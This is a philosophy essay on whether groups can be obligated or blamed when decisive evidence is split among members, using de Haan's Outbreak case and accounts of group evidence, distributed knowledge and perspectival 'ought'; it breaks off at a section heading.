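# Whether a Group Can Be Obligated by Evidence That No Single Member Holds

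## The problem: evidence split between people who could have acted

Most writing in ethics is about a single person who knows certain facts, or could have found them out. The question is what that person ought to do and whether others may fairly blame him or her for not doing it. But members of a group often hold different pieces of information, and sometimes the pieces together show plainly what somebody should do, although no piece does so on its own. Philosophers who write on collective responsibility disagree about whether such a group should have acted, and courts face a similar question when they ask what a company knew.

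The Outbreak case in Niels de Haan's *Collective culpable ignorance* (2021) isolates the problem well. Two scientists, John and Eve, belong to a think-tank whose job is to protect the world from three diseases, X, Y and Z. John studies X, an infectious virus, and proves conclusively that under very specific circumstances it mutates into a highly contagious and deadly hybrid, X*. Eve studies the environmental and social side of Y and Z, and proves conclusively that in a certain environment these two diseases bring about exactly those circumstances. Nobody has both results, but anyone who did could infer that an outbreak of X* in that environment is imminent, and de Haan stipulates that this inference is not too difficult.

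The think-tank's norms require members to share any relevant knowledge they have and to keep confidential whatever others share with them. John and Eve know both norms, and each knows that he or she ought to present the new result. But both keep quiet at several meetings, because each fears that somebody will steal the idea and publish it first. Then X* breaks out and hundreds of people die. If the two had shared their results and drawn the conclusion, there would have been time to prevent the outbreak.

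The confidentiality norm matters because, as De Haan adds, nobody had ever broken the think-tank's norms, so fear of theft is a poor reason for silence. The think-tank's purpose also makes it obvious that a finding about X might matter to another member. But John could not have worked out from his own data that an outbreak was coming, since only Eve had the other half of the evidence and she was not sharing it. Eve was in the same position. Each withheld a result to get the credit for it, which seems a lesser wrong than ignoring a known danger, or at least a different one.

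De Haan also gives a version in which nobody hides anything. John's task is to keep up with studies in virology, and Eve's is to keep up with environmental and sociological studies. One of the two crucial findings is in the material available to John and the other is in Eve's, but both are too lazy to go through their material before the meeting. The evidence is still split between them, even though neither has learned anything to withhold.

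Similarly, suppose a company runs several copies of one AI model, each with its own information. One copy helps a customer order a common solvent, another helps the same customer with a timer circuit, and a third looks up when a certain building is full. Each request looks harmless on its own, but together they suggest a danger that no single copy has enough information to detect.

It is natural to say of John and Eve that they should have stopped the outbreak, and to say it with some heat. That remark runs together three questions:

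1. Ought John and Eve, taken together, to have acted against the coming outbreak, given that neither of them knew about it?
2. Are John and Eve, taken together, to blame for not preventing it?
3. Does a yes to either question say anything more than that each of them should have shared what he or she had, or asked for what he or she lacked?

People can have an obligation to act without being to blame for failing to, since they often have a good excuse. Less obviously, the pair may be to blame without having had an obligation together. De Haan holds that John and Eve are together to blame, and leaves open whether they had any obligation together. On his account, a philosopher could blame the pair while holding that each of them broke only an individual duty.

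The answer to the question about sharing and asking determines how much the other two questions matter. Each scientist had what de Haan calls a duty of exchange, a duty to pass on information that may matter to the others when the group is pursuing something morally weighty. In the lazy version, each instead broke a duty of inquiry, a duty to look for or ask for information that one lacks. Perhaps "they should have acted" is only shorthand for a list of such duties. In that case, the two scientists in Outbreak should have talked or read more, and ethics needs no new kind of obligation to describe what went wrong. Or perhaps there is a further obligation beyond those duties, and we need to explain what it is and who bears it.

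### Obligation, blame and excuse

An obligation here means something an agent morally must do once all the considerations for and against are in. Philosophers call this an all-things-considered obligation and contrast it, as Björnsson (2019) does in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, with a pro tanto obligation, which counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed. John has some reason to protect his claim to a discovery, but it carries little weight against the chance of a deadly epidemic.

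Blame here means a response to a moral agent for something wrong or otherwise objectionable in the agent's conduct, attitudes or character, not the merely causal sense in which a hurricane is to blame for a ruined harbour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), theorists disagree about whether this response is fundamentally a judgement, an emotion, a change in one's desires or intentions, or whatever performs a certain function, such as protest. De Haan uses an emotional account, on which being blameworthy for something means being a proper target of resentment, indignation or guilt for it. This notion is awkward to apply to a group, because it is unclear who would feel the guilt if no member is individually at fault.

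Philosophers usually hold that an agent is to blame for an act only if they had enough control over it and were in a good enough position to know what they were doing and what might come of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition. Outbreak is a puzzle about the epistemic condition, because nobody forced John or Eve to stay silent, and they could have done plenty about the outbreak if they had seen it coming.

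An excuse makes it inappropriate to blame someone on a particular occasion, even though that person can in general be blamed. (Someone who cannot reflect on how to behave at all, such as a very young child, has an exemption instead.) Ignorance is a standard excuse. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, give the example of a host who spoons sugar into a guest's tea with no idea that it contains arsenic. The host has an excuse. If a flatmate mentioned the arsenic at breakfast and the host was not listening, the excuse is much weaker. That would be culpable ignorance, which does not excuse the agent because the agent is to blame for it. Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *How We Fail to Know*, reports Gideon Rosen's influential view that ignorance is blameworthy only if the agent earlier failed to do something that he or she was obliged to do in order to know more.

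Nearly everyone agrees that blameless ignorance of the facts removes blame, but Alvarez and Littlejohn note that philosophers still dispute whether it also removes the obligation. On one view, the host who unknowingly poisoned the guest did wrong but has an excuse. On the other, the host did nothing wrong. Alvarez and Littlejohn take the first view, and Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, illustrates it with a man who leaves a cloakroom in somebody else's jacket, which is identical to his own, with no way of knowing the difference. He violates the owner's right, though indignation at him would be out of place. Graham calls this blameless wrongdoing. So when someone defends John and Eve by saying that they did not know, it matters whether this means they had no obligation to act, or had one but should not be blamed for failing to meet it.

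### What someone ought to do, given what

Which of those defences is available depends partly on what "ought" means. Whiting gives an example in *Guided by the Truth*. Franklin asks Sally for a peanut. He is allergic, and eating it will send him into anaphylactic shock. Sally has no evidence of this and no way to find out, and Franklin has assured her that he has no allergies. Ought she to refuse?

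Sally *objectively* ought to refuse to give Franklin the peanut, because the objective ought depends on all the facts, whether or not anyone knows them. The *evidence-relative* ought is what an agent should do given a particular body of evidence, and given the evidence Sally has, she may hand over the peanut. The *belief-relative* ought depends on what the agent actually believes, sensibly or not. It can differ from the evidence-relative ought. Suppose Franklin wears a medical bracelet with the word "peanuts" on it, and Sally reads it but draws no conclusion. She now has evidence against giving him the peanut, but she still believes nothing that counts against it.

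The threefold distinction comes from Derek Parfit, and Jonathan Dancy and Daniel Muñoz examine his version in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*. Parfit defines the relative senses by supposition. An act is wrong relative to the evidence if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense, supposing that the agent believes whatever the available evidence decisively supports and that those beliefs are true. Dancy and Muñoz do not much like a long list of separate senses. They would rather have a single "ought" and vary what comes after the word "given", but they doubt that this works. For instance, the question of what one ought to do "given only" a promise has no answer, because whether a promise binds depends on other facts, such as whether the person made it freely.

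Whiting and Graham both resist the idea that the dispute disappears once we say that Sally ought to refuse in one sense and may hand over the peanut in another. A conscientious person who wonders what to do is asking a single question, and philosophers can still disagree about whether its answer depends on the facts or on the person's view of them.

For groups, the first difficulty is what the phrase "the available evidence" means. Dancy and Muñoz list "given the evidence available" and "given the evidence available to her" as separate questions. The difference is often small with one agent, but in Outbreak it changes the verdict. Relative to John's evidence alone, or to Eve's alone, emergency measures in Eve's environment are not called for. Relative to their pooled evidence, meaning everything that at least one of them has, they ought to raise the alarm at once. They also objectively ought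 to do so, since the outbreak really is coming. But nobody ever had all of the pooled evidence, and it is not obvious in what sense the two of them had it together.

### Groups, and what is true of people only together

It also matters whether "the two of them" are a group agent or an unorganised group. A group agent has a decision procedure that lets it form and act on views of its own. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, by List, gives corporations, courts and states as examples. For List, any agent must represent how things are, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings in line with both. List argues that groups that meet this description really are agents, because social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as such. An unorganised group is a collection of agents with no shared decision procedure, such as the pedestrians on a street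 at a given moment. Cooperation alone does not turn people into a group agent. On List's account, when workers strike, the agents are still the individual workers.

Outbreak contains one group of each sort. The think-tank is plausibly a group agent. John and Eve, considered as a pair, are not, even though both belong to the think-tank: the pair has no meetings, no chair and no way of deciding anything. One can ask the three questions about the think-tank or about the pair, and the answers need not match. (Schwenkenbecher uses "group" for everything from chance bystanders to corporations, which is handy so long as one remembers to say which is meant.)

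The pair is the harder case. Many philosophers hold that only moral agents have obligations, and a pair of people with no organisation does not look like a moral agent. Yet, as Björnsson points out, people constantly blame such groups. They blame their divorced parents for not keeping up a decent relationship, voters for electing corrupt leaders, and people who have known about the risks of greenhouse gases for doing too little about them. In the climate example, the members know the relevant facts and fail to act on them. John and Eve do not know the relevant fact, so any claim that they should have acted has to account for their ignorance as well as the pair's apparent lack of agency.

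The distinction in logic between distributive and collective predicates helps in stating such claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004) calls a predicate distributive if its meaning alone guarantees that it holds of some things exactly when it holds of each of them. If the cups are on the table, each cup is on the table. A collective predicate can hold of several things together without holding of each, as when people form a circle. McKay's (2006) examples include being fifty in number and surrounding a building, and de Haan uses "we surround the building" to explain what he means about John and Eve. Their ignorance is distributive, since each of them is ignorant of the coming outbreak. If they have enough evidence to predict it, they have it collectively. The dispute is about whether "ought to have acted" and "are to blame" are distributive, like the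 ignorance, or collective, like the evidence.

Philosophers call a claim irreducibly collective when it is true of the members together but not of any one of them. Blomberg and Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, apply the phrase to obligations in a stronger sense, on which the group's obligation does not even imply that its members have any obligation to contribute. In the weaker sense, the word "irreducibly" can mislead, because facts about individuals can still explain the claim completely. No one person surrounds a building, for example, but where each person stands fully explains why the group surrounds it. The same could be true of John and Eve. Even if the pair is to blame and neither scientist is, what each should have told the other might fully explain why.

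## When evidence held by separate members counts as the group's evidence

If the two findings in Outbreak were the pair's evidence, then John and Eve together had proof of a coming epidemic and did nothing with it. If one finding was only John's evidence and the other only Eve's, the pair had no warning, and anyone who thinks it should have acted needs another reason.

Evidence matters to groups for much the same reason as it does to individuals. Jessica Brown's *Group evidence* (2022) compares a parent who receives evidence that some mushrooms are poisonous with a government whose evidence suggests that its new policy is harming the environment. The parent needs to reconsider before serving the mushrooms, and so does the government before continuing the policy.

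Hedden argues in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* that it is a mistake to skip the group's evidence and simply combine the members' opinions, by a vote or an average. In one of his examples, an urn holds equal numbers of black cubes, white cubes, black balls and white balls, and somebody draws an object at random. If two people each learn that the object is black, each should be 50% confident that it is a black cube, and sharing what they learned would not change that. If one learns that it is black and the other learns that it is a cube, each should again be 50% confident, but together they have enough evidence to be certain. Their opinions about whether it is a black cube are the same in both cases, so no method of combining those opinions can distinguish the cases.

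How confident the two people should be *as a group* in the second case depends on what counts as the group's evidence. If we combine what they each have, the group should be 100% confident. If we count only what both have, the group's evidence is only that the object is black or a cube, since each member can infer that much. This leaves three of the four kinds of object, so the group should be one-third confident, making it less confident than either member.

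Both of these answers come from summative accounts, which work out what evidence a group has from what each member has.

### Adding up what the members have

On the pooled account, a group has whatever evidence any of its members has. The pair in Outbreak then had both findings, and so did the think-tank, even though John and Eve kept quiet at the meetings. This fits the natural complaint that they had everything they needed.

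There is a picture that makes pooling attractive. Brown (2022), in *Group Belief for a Reason*, takes from Lara Buchak and Philip Pettit the idea that members are "evidence channels". A person receives evidence through the senses, and perhaps a group receives it through its members. (Hedden reads Buchak and Pettit differently, as holding that a claim is evidence for a group when a majority of members believe it.)

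Brown rejects the pooled account on three grounds, one of which is that it would routinely give groups inconsistent evidence. If evidence can be false, one member may have evidence that a bridge is open while another has evidence that it is closed, and the group would have both. A defender of pooling can answer that only truths are evidence, and truths never contradict each other. Hedden accepts this restriction for independent reasons and reports that most epistemologists do too. Its drawback is that somebody who reasonably but wrongly thinks the bridge is closed no longer has that as evidence, and at most has the fact that the map shows it closed. But the objection is unlikely to decide the matter, and it does not arise in Outbreak, because both findings are true.

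Brown's objection from secrets is harder to answer. Suppose a member of a university department has signed a contract to move elsewhere and has told nobody. The move is part of that person's evidence, but it seems plainly wrong to count it as part of the department's. Brown also doubts that a group's evidence includes whatever its members happen to know about matters irrelevant to its interests. A defender could exclude irrelevant matters by counting only evidence that bears on the group's business, but this would not exclude the secret, because who will be teaching next year matters a great deal to the department.

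Alternatively, the defender could count only the evidence that members owe to the group. The think-tank's norms required John and Eve to present their findings, whereas a lecturer may be entitled to keep a new job quiet for a while. This distinguishes the two cases correctly. But it makes the group's evidence depend on what members have a duty to share, so we could no longer use the group's evidence to explain that duty. It also doesn't help if we consider John and Eve as a pair apart from the think-tank, because the pair has no norms of its own.

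An example in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* (Kallestrup 2022) raises a similar problem for pooling. Seven students make up both the Library Committee and the Squash Club. Kallestrup argues that these are two groups because they have different structures and could have had different members. On the pooled account, the two groups must still have exactly the same evidence. If the club's treasurer notices that the squash budget does not add up, the Library Committee has evidence of it too.

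The remaining objection is that a pooled account credits groups with evidence that they neither know nor believe. Brown (2023), in *Group belief and direction of fit*, gives the example of a wedding guest who is completely unaware that the buffet sandwiches are infected with salmonella. That fact is not part of the guest's evidence. Many philosophers generalise the point into a doxastic (belief-related) constraint that a claim is part of a subject's evidence only if the subject stands in the right relation to it, such as knowing it or justifiably believing it. But a group does not know or believe something merely because one member does. If one believer were enough, any group whose members disagreed would believe contradictions.

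One reply is that the group is at least *in a position to know* whatever its members could tell it. Brown answers that philosophers normally use this phrase for what someone could learn from evidence they already have, without further investigation, and that asking people questions is further investigation. Simion, Kelp and Pettigrove (2024), in *Group Evidence, Group Belief, and Group Responsibility Transmission*, use the phrase more broadly. They hold that a group's evidence consists of facts that bear on a claim and that the group is in a position to know, meaning that it is a type of group that can take up those facts and revise its views accordingly. A think-tank whose experts present their results at meetings arguably meets this condition, while a mere pair of people does not.

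A defender might also point out that individuals often fail to connect things they know. Somebody who had read both John's and Eve's findings might have missed the connection, but would still have had the evidence. Brown considers a similar defence of summative accounts of belief and replies with the case of another department. Its members all believe that Dr X will be the next chair, since it is her turn and she is obviously competent. Then the principal of the university tells Dr X privately that she will not be. On the pooled account, the department's evidence has changed, but its other members still believe she will be chair. They believe this because they have not heard the news, rather than because they failed to connect two simple facts.

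This reply seems right, and it makes the pooled account hard to accept as an account of what evidence a group *has*. But the narrower notion of reachable evidence is still useful. A group's reachable evidence is the part of the pooled evidence that its members could bring together in time, where doing so would be worth the effort. Both findings in Outbreak were reachable, because John and Eve attended the same meetings, had a trustworthy promise of confidentiality and needed only an easy inference. This does not imply that the pair already had the evidence.

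### Counting only what most members have

On the shared account, a group has a claim as evidence exactly when most of its members do. Brown finds it too demanding to require that all members have it. A government can have evidence that unemployment is falling even if one minister has not read the briefing.

A majority of two people is both of them, so on this account John and Eve together had neither finding as evidence. If the other members of the think-tank had not come across the findings on their own, the think-tank did not have them as evidence either. The account also deals well with the lecturer's new job, which is not part of the department's evidence until enough people hear about it.

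But facts can be widely shared one by one and still never come together in anybody's head. In an example of Brown's, ten detectives all believe that a local criminal, Bill, is guilty of a murder. All ten know that he has confessed and that his fingerprints were on the victim's wallet. There are five other relevant facts:

- The murder took place at Edinburgh Waverley station at 11.00.
- Bill was in Inverkeithing at 10.25.
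- Local trains leave Inverkeithing for Waverley at 0, 20 and 40 minutes past the hour and take ten minutes.
- The Aberdeen to London train due at Inverkeithing at 10.30 was running 30 minutes late.
- When that train runs 30 minutes late, local services from Inverkeithing do too.

The detectives also know that the train is the fastest way to Edinburgh. Together, these facts clear Bill, because the 10.40 did not leave until 11.10. (This assumes that the delay affected only trains due after 10.30. If the 10.00 had also left half an hour late, he would have had plenty of time.) Each of the five facts is known to eight of the ten detectives, but every detective is missing one. So each reasonably thinks that Bill is guilty, although on the shared account the team's evidence shows that he is innocent.

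Brown uses the case to argue that if a group believes whatever most of its members believe, its beliefs will not reliably follow its evidence. The case also undermines the main reason for preferring shared to pooled evidence, that a group should not count as having information only one member has. The detectives cannot use the facts that clear Bill until somebody puts them together, and the same was true of John and Eve's facts. Yet on the shared account, only the detectives had the decisive evidence.

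### What the group itself knows

On non-summative accounts, a group's evidence is not a function of its members' evidence, so a group can have evidence that none of its members has and lack evidence that all of them have. Hedden sketches, without firmly endorsing, one such account on which a group's evidence is whatever the group itself knows. Knowing something requires believing it, and on a functionalist theory, a belief is any state that plays the role of a belief, which includes responding to evidence and guiding action. What a group believes, and therefore what evidence it has, will then depend on how it takes votes, who reports to whom, and what it does with the reports.

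Brown's book *Groups as epistemic and moral agents* (2024) defends a non-summative, functionalist view of group evidence, belief and knowledge. An example from Brown's earlier work shows how a group might know something that no member knows. A company can safely start production only if a complicated condition holds. Different workers enter different parts of the information into an automatic system, which combines them and sends a worker, Jones, an instruction to start the process. The company knows that the condition holds and acts on that knowledge when Jones flicks the switch, though Jones need only know that the instruction came through.

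The information in Outbreak is similarly distributed, but no system combines it. Neither finding affected what the think-tank believed or did. On a functionalist account, then, neither finding was part of the think-tank's evidence, and the pair had no evidence of its own because it had no way of forming beliefs.

Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, make the role of organisation more explicit. They hold that a group's knowledge depends on whether it has an epistemic structure that works appropriately for the group's purposes in acting. They use "epistemic structure" to mean an arrangement for gathering, keeping and processing information, and it can include computers and notebooks as well as people. Their main example comes from Jennifer Lackey, who adapted it from Deborah Tollefsen. The 47 members of the UN Population Commission separately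 enter data into a computer, which calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically sends this result to the *New York Times*. No member is aware that the rate is rising.

Lackey denies that the commission knows the result. Sending it to the newspaper may be no more an action of the commission than the opening of an automatic door is. If the members then had to vote on more funding for programmes for Latinos, they would vote no, because they have no evidence of an increase. The supposed knowledge would therefore have no connection with what the commission does.

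Hiller and Randall reply that a vote of uninformed members is the wrong way to use this knowledge. The commission could have voted in advance to raise the funding if the computer reported an increase. They compare the commission with the USS Palau, a navy ship whose crew members each contribute a piece of information about its position. No crew member knows where the ship is, but the ship navigates successfully, and surveying the crew about its position would be pointless. This seems a good reply, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that a ship's crew literally knows things. Kallestrup is sceptical for another reason. In a later exchange in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, he argues that knowledge plausibly requires at least a disposition to believe, so Hiller and Randall need to explain how a group comes to have that disposition.

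Hiller and Randall do not think a group knows something just because the information is accessible to members who need it. This matters for Outbreak, where John's finding was accessible in that sense, since a colleague could have asked about it. But the think-tank relied on its meetings to combine findings, and the meetings did not combine these two.

A structure can work without gathering everything in one place. Brown's example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that took over a hundred mathematicians several decades to prove. By one estimate, the proof fills 300 to 500 papers and 5,000 to 10,000 pages. No central clearing house collected the results, and no individual could check them all. Mathematicians can still rely on the theorem because, if part of it contained a serious error, somebody who understood that part would probably have noticed by now. In Outbreak,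 by contrast, nobody was in a position to notice that the two findings belonged together.

The main difficulty for non-summative accounts is that a group can apparently reduce its evidence by organising itself badly. Lackey raises a version of this worry in The Philosophers' Magazine. She imagines that everybody at the tobacco company Philip Morris knows the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but for legal and financial reasons they refuse to jointly accept it as a reason for the company to act. If a group's reasons are those that its members jointly accept, the company has no reason to print warning labels. Lackey finds this absurd and concludes that "groups cannot pick and choose what evidence is available to them".

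Functionalists can partly avoid this objection. A company that quietly sets money aside for lawsuits over lung cancer is acting as if it believed that smoking is dangerous, whatever its members agree to accept. But if a company ensures that worrying results never leave the laboratory, it may behave exactly like one that is unaware of the danger, and a functionalist will then have to say that it lacks the evidence.

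That may be the correct description, provided we can still criticise the arrangement. Simion and colleagues do so by distinguishing the evidence a group has from the evidence it *should have had*, given its social role. In their example, four scientists do their own jobs impeccably while developing a medicine, but their group, ScienceLab, has flawed safety checks through no fault of theirs, and nobody discovers the medicine's horrible side effects. Simion and colleagues hold that ScienceLab should have had evidence of the side effects, because a group with its role should have had good checks. Similarly, a think-tank whose job is to protect the world from three diseases should have had a reliable way of connecting findings about them. John and Eve have no such role as a pair, so this argument supports criticising only the think-tank.

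### What full disclosure would bring out

Lackey explains when a group's belief is justified but does not define group evidence. The members' combined evidence plays a more limited role in her account than in the pooled account.

She begins from a problem with counting justified believers. Ninety-nine prison guards know that only three inmates, Alan, Bart and Chris, could be planning an escape. A third of the guards justifiably believe that only Alan is planning one, a third that only Bart is, and a third that only Chris is. All 99 infer that somebody is planning an escape, so by a majority rule the group justifiably believes this. But for each inmate, 66 guards justifiably believe that he is not planning an escape, so by the same rule the group also justifiably believes that nobody is.

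Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief*, sets out Lackey's solution, which has two conditions. A group justifiably believes a claim if and only if:

1. A significant percentage of its operative members justifiably believe the claim, on grounds that are coherent when combined. (Operative members are those who have a role in settling what the group believes.)
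2. If the members fully disclosed their relevant evidence and reasoned about it as they should, nothing would emerge that left the claim insufficiently probable.

The prison guards fail the coherence requirement, and a case of 100 museum guards shows why disclosure is also needed. The museum guards all believe that a man stole a painting. Twenty saw the thief leave the men's bathroom, twenty noticed a goatee, twenty heard somebody greet the thief as "Sir", twenty heard a baritone voice, and twenty believe that the thief's name is William. These grounds are compatible, but each set of twenty also has evidence against another set's grounds. For example, the guards who rely on the bathroom know that the goatee was fake, and those who rely on the goatee know that the bathroom was a family bathroom. If all the guards shared their evidence, they would have no reason left to think that the thief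 was a man. So Lackey judges that the group's belief is unjustified, although every guard's belief is justified.

Applied to Outbreak, her account implies that scattered evidence can remove a group's justification for a belief but cannot by itself justify a new one. No operative member of the think-tank believed that an outbreak was imminent, so the think-tank did not justifiably believe it. Even if most members reasonably believed that X posed no immediate danger, the think-tank was not justified in believing this, because full disclosure would have brought out both findings. Someone who accepts this could criticise the think-tank for complacency without holding that it had grounds to raise the alarm.

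Kang (2026) argues that Lackey's position is inconsistent. She holds that a group believes something only if a significant percentage of its operative members do, but allows that evidence held by a minority can sometimes be the group's evidence. If only what a subject takes to be true can be evidence for it, she cannot have both. This is the doxastic constraint again, and it is a serious problem if Lackey means that the group *possesses* the minority's evidence. (Her attitude to pooling is not simple, as she also rejects the legal doctrine that adds employees' knowledge together.)

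Silva describes a way out. Suppose an expert tells you that there is conclusive evidence for some claim in theoretical physics, and you have no reason to distrust the expert. The evidence affects what you may rationally believe, even if you could not understand it and so do not possess it. Perhaps members' evidence can likewise affect the justification of a group's belief without becoming the group's evidence. A defender of pooling could retreat to this position too. They would keep the most plausible part of the pooled account, that John and Eve's findings affected what the think-tank was entitled to believe, but give up the claim that the think-tank had the evidence.

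Silva supports the idea with an example in which three detectives investigate a possible theft by one of three suspects, all called Hank. The detectives tell each other only that their evidence strongly supports the claim that somebody stole the painting. If all their evidence points to the same Hank, the team seems justified in believing that there was a theft. If each detective's evidence points to a different Hank, the team doesn't seem justified, even though the conversation is the same. In a third version, the detectives stop after ten minutes, when in five more they would have learned that the curator had moved the painting for an exhibition. The team is again unjustified, this time because of evidence that its members should have had.

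Silva's account requires that the group respond responsibly to evidence that supports its belief, and that the total evidence of *enough* operative members does not defeat that support. He objects to Lackey's requirement that individual members justifiably believe the claim, because a group can handle its members' evidence properly even when each of them handles it badly. In a large think-tank, though, it is unclear whether two silent members would count as enough under Silva's condition. Lackey's condition of full disclosure avoids this uncertainty because it includes what every member would reveal.

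### Distributed knowledge

Logicians have a precise way of describing what scattered information would show if somebody combined it. They start with possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might be. An agent knows a claim if it is true in every world that the agent's information leaves open. Baltag and Smets (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge*, write R_a for the relation that links each world to the worlds that agent a cannot rule out there. For a group G, they take the intersection of these relations:

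R_G = ⋂ R_a, for all a in G

A group has *distributed knowledge* of a claim when the claim is true in every possible world that no member can rule out. If one member can rule out a world, it is ruled out for the group.

Suppose that A knows p and B knows that p implies q, and that p and q are both true. There are four possibilities:

| World | For A | For B | For A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
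| p and q | open | open | open |
| p and not q | open | closed | closed |
| not p, but q | closed | open | closed |
| neither p nor q | closed | open | closed |

Neither A nor B knows q, because A cannot rule out the second world and B cannot rule out the fourth. But only the first world is open for both, and q is true there, so A and B have distributed knowledge of q. Outbreak has this form. Eve knows that Y and Z bring about certain circumstances, and John knows that if those circumstances come about, X will mutate. Their pooled evidence is these two findings, and their distributed knowledge also includes the conclusion that X will mutate.

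Distributed knowledge need not be known by anyone. Baltag and Smets call it a *potential* attitude because it concerns what a group could come to know by combining its members' information. The definition applies to any collection of people, even people who have never communicated or even heard of each other, so meeting it does not show that John and Eve were a group agent with a view about the outbreak.

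The potential is also somewhat idealised. In these logics, agents know every logical consequence of what they know, so a mathematician who knows some axioms knows all the theorems that follow from them. De Haan avoids this problem by stipulating that the inference in Outbreak is not too difficult. Dong (2024), in *Permissible Knowledge Pooling*, adds that a group's distributed knowledge can go beyond what its members could learn by telling each other what they know. This can happen when a member's information separates two worlds where exactly the same sentences of the language are true. The example of A and B avoids this second problem, since A only has to tell B that p is true.

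Combining information is not always good. In Dong's main example, one company server links users to ID numbers, and another links ID numbers to the websites people visit. A customer with access to both could find out who visits which website, so data protection law forbids the company to sell access to both at once. The two servers have distributed knowledge that the customer should not have.

There is another reason why distributed knowledge cannot guide the people who have it. Only truths can be distributed knowledge, so if Eve had known that she and John had distributed knowledge of a coming outbreak, she could have inferred that an outbreak was coming. As long as neither of them knew about the outbreak, neither could know that they had distributed knowledge of it.

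People can, however, know that they would find an answer by talking without knowing what the answer is. Baltag and Smets describe a closed box that contains a penny and a quarter. Alice learns which side of the penny is up, Bob learns which side of the quarter is up, and Charles learns only whether the two coins match. None of them knows how both coins lie, but any two could work it out together. Each also knows what kind of information the others have, so Alice knows that she can find out by asking either Bob or Charles, whereas John did not know that Eve had found anything.

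## Which evidence fixes what the group ought to do

Even once we know what evidence a group has, we still need to know whether its obligations depend on that evidence, on further evidence it could have obtained, or on the facts. Philosophers have mostly debated this question using cases with a single agent, very often a doctor.

Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, describes a doctor whose patient will soon die without treatment. After studying the evidence carefully, she concludes that treatment A will cure him and treatment B will kill him, but the reverse is true. *Objectivists*, such as G. E. Moore, hold that she ought to give B, because what people ought to do does not depend on what they know. *Perspectivists*, such as H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross, hold that she ought to give A, because what people ought to do depends on their beliefs or their evidence.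 Kiesewetter defends the view that it depends on their evidence. If it depended on their beliefs, people could seemingly escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth, however strong the evidence for it.

Like Whiting and Graham, Kiesewetter denies that separating two senses of "ought" ends the dispute. The doctor can consistently believe that she ought to give A in one sense and B in the other, but she cannot sensibly intend both to give A and not to give it. She has to decide by one of the two "oughts", and the two camps disagree about which.

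### Why tie obligation to evidence

The best-known argument for perspectivism is based on an example by Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill has no way to tell which is which.

Jill should obviously give drug A. But one of the other two drugs is the perfect cure, so an objectivist has to say she ought to give that one. Objectivists usually reply by separating obligation from blame. They say that if drug C is the cure, she ought to give it, but trying it would be reckless and nobody could blame her for giving A.

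Kiesewetter's answer is that this leaves no route by which Jill could arrive at A. People who are unsure of the facts can often follow their best guess about what they objectively ought to do. Jill can't, because she knows for certain that A is not it. And since a rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do, a convinced objectivist in Jill's position would have to rule A out. She would then be accepting a 50% risk of killing someone for a 50% chance of clearing up a skin complaint. (Some objectivists now accept that Jill ought to give A and argue that their view can allow it.)

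The argument assumes that an "ought" must be able to guide the person it applies to. Way and Whiting, in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, identify its crucial premise as roughly that you ought to do something only if you can do it for the right reasons. Somebody who gave the patient drug C on a hunch would do what is objectively best by luck. If this premise is correct, it matters a great deal for groups. Neither John nor Eve had any idea that an outbreak was coming, so neither could have raised the alarm for that reason.

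### The adviser who knows more

Perspectivism has trouble accounting for advice. Suppose Jill, while deciding, asks for help from someone who knows that C is the cure. That person would naturally tell her, "You ought to give C". It would be bizarre to say, "You ought to give A, because you don't know which of the others is lethal". But if what Jill ought to do depends on her evidence, the second answer seems to be the true one.

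An objectivist has no such difficulty, since the adviser knows more of the facts that determine what Jill ought to do. Perspectivists have tried two quick replies, and Kiesewetter rejects both. One is that the adviser says something that isn't true yet but that the advice helps to make true, much as people giving directions say "You want to go left at the light" to a driver who doesn't yet want to. On this view, the advice is still false when the adviser gives it. The other reply is that the adviser is using a different "ought", relative to the adviser's own evidence. But then Jill and the adviser do not disagree when she says "I ought to give A" and the adviser says "No, you ought to give C", and Jill has nothing to take back when she changes her mind.

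On his own solution, what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence available to her when she *acts*, which may be better than the evidence she has when somebody judges what she ought to do. By the time she acts, the adviser will have told her about C, so "You ought to give C" is literally true. This also fits how Jill would think about her own case. If she knows that other people in the room know which drug is the cure, she should say that she doesn't know yet what she ought to do, rather than that she ought to give A.

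The details matter for groups, because information can fail to get through in several ways:

- If the adviser is out of earshot, Jill ought to give A.
- If she has good reason to distrust the adviser, she ought to give A.
- If she distrusts the adviser for no good reason, she ought to give C, because she would believe the adviser if she were reasoning properly.
- If a bystander knows the answer and refuses to share it, she ought to give A.

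The last verdict implies that the bystander could know that C is the cure and still truthfully say "You ought to give A." Kiesewetter accepts this but thinks the remark would be misleading, because people who say what somebody ought to do normally suggest that they are using the best information they could share with that person.

Looking for evidence still poses a problem for this account. Suppose Jill must decide tomorrow, and a night in the library would show her that C is the cure. If she goes to bed instead, her evidence in the morning will support A, so on this account she ought to give A. Either way she can correctly answer "What ought I to do?", so it is hard to see why going to the library counts as a way of finding out what she ought to do.

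Kiesewetter therefore revises the account so that what Jill ought to do tomorrow depends on the evidence she would have then *if she looked for evidence from now on as she ought to*. The definition is not circular, because whether she ought to look depends on her present evidence.

He does not say that what Jill ought to do depends on the best evidence she could possibly get. Suppose everything she knows suggests that she should look in medical journals, but the journals contain nothing useful. Unknown to her, a former colleague recently discovered the answer and would tell her if she called. If the best obtainable evidence determined what she ought to do, she ought to give C. But she could search exactly as she should and never be in a position to give C responsibly. The colleague's discovery therefore does not affect what she ought to do.

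### When the advisers are members of the group

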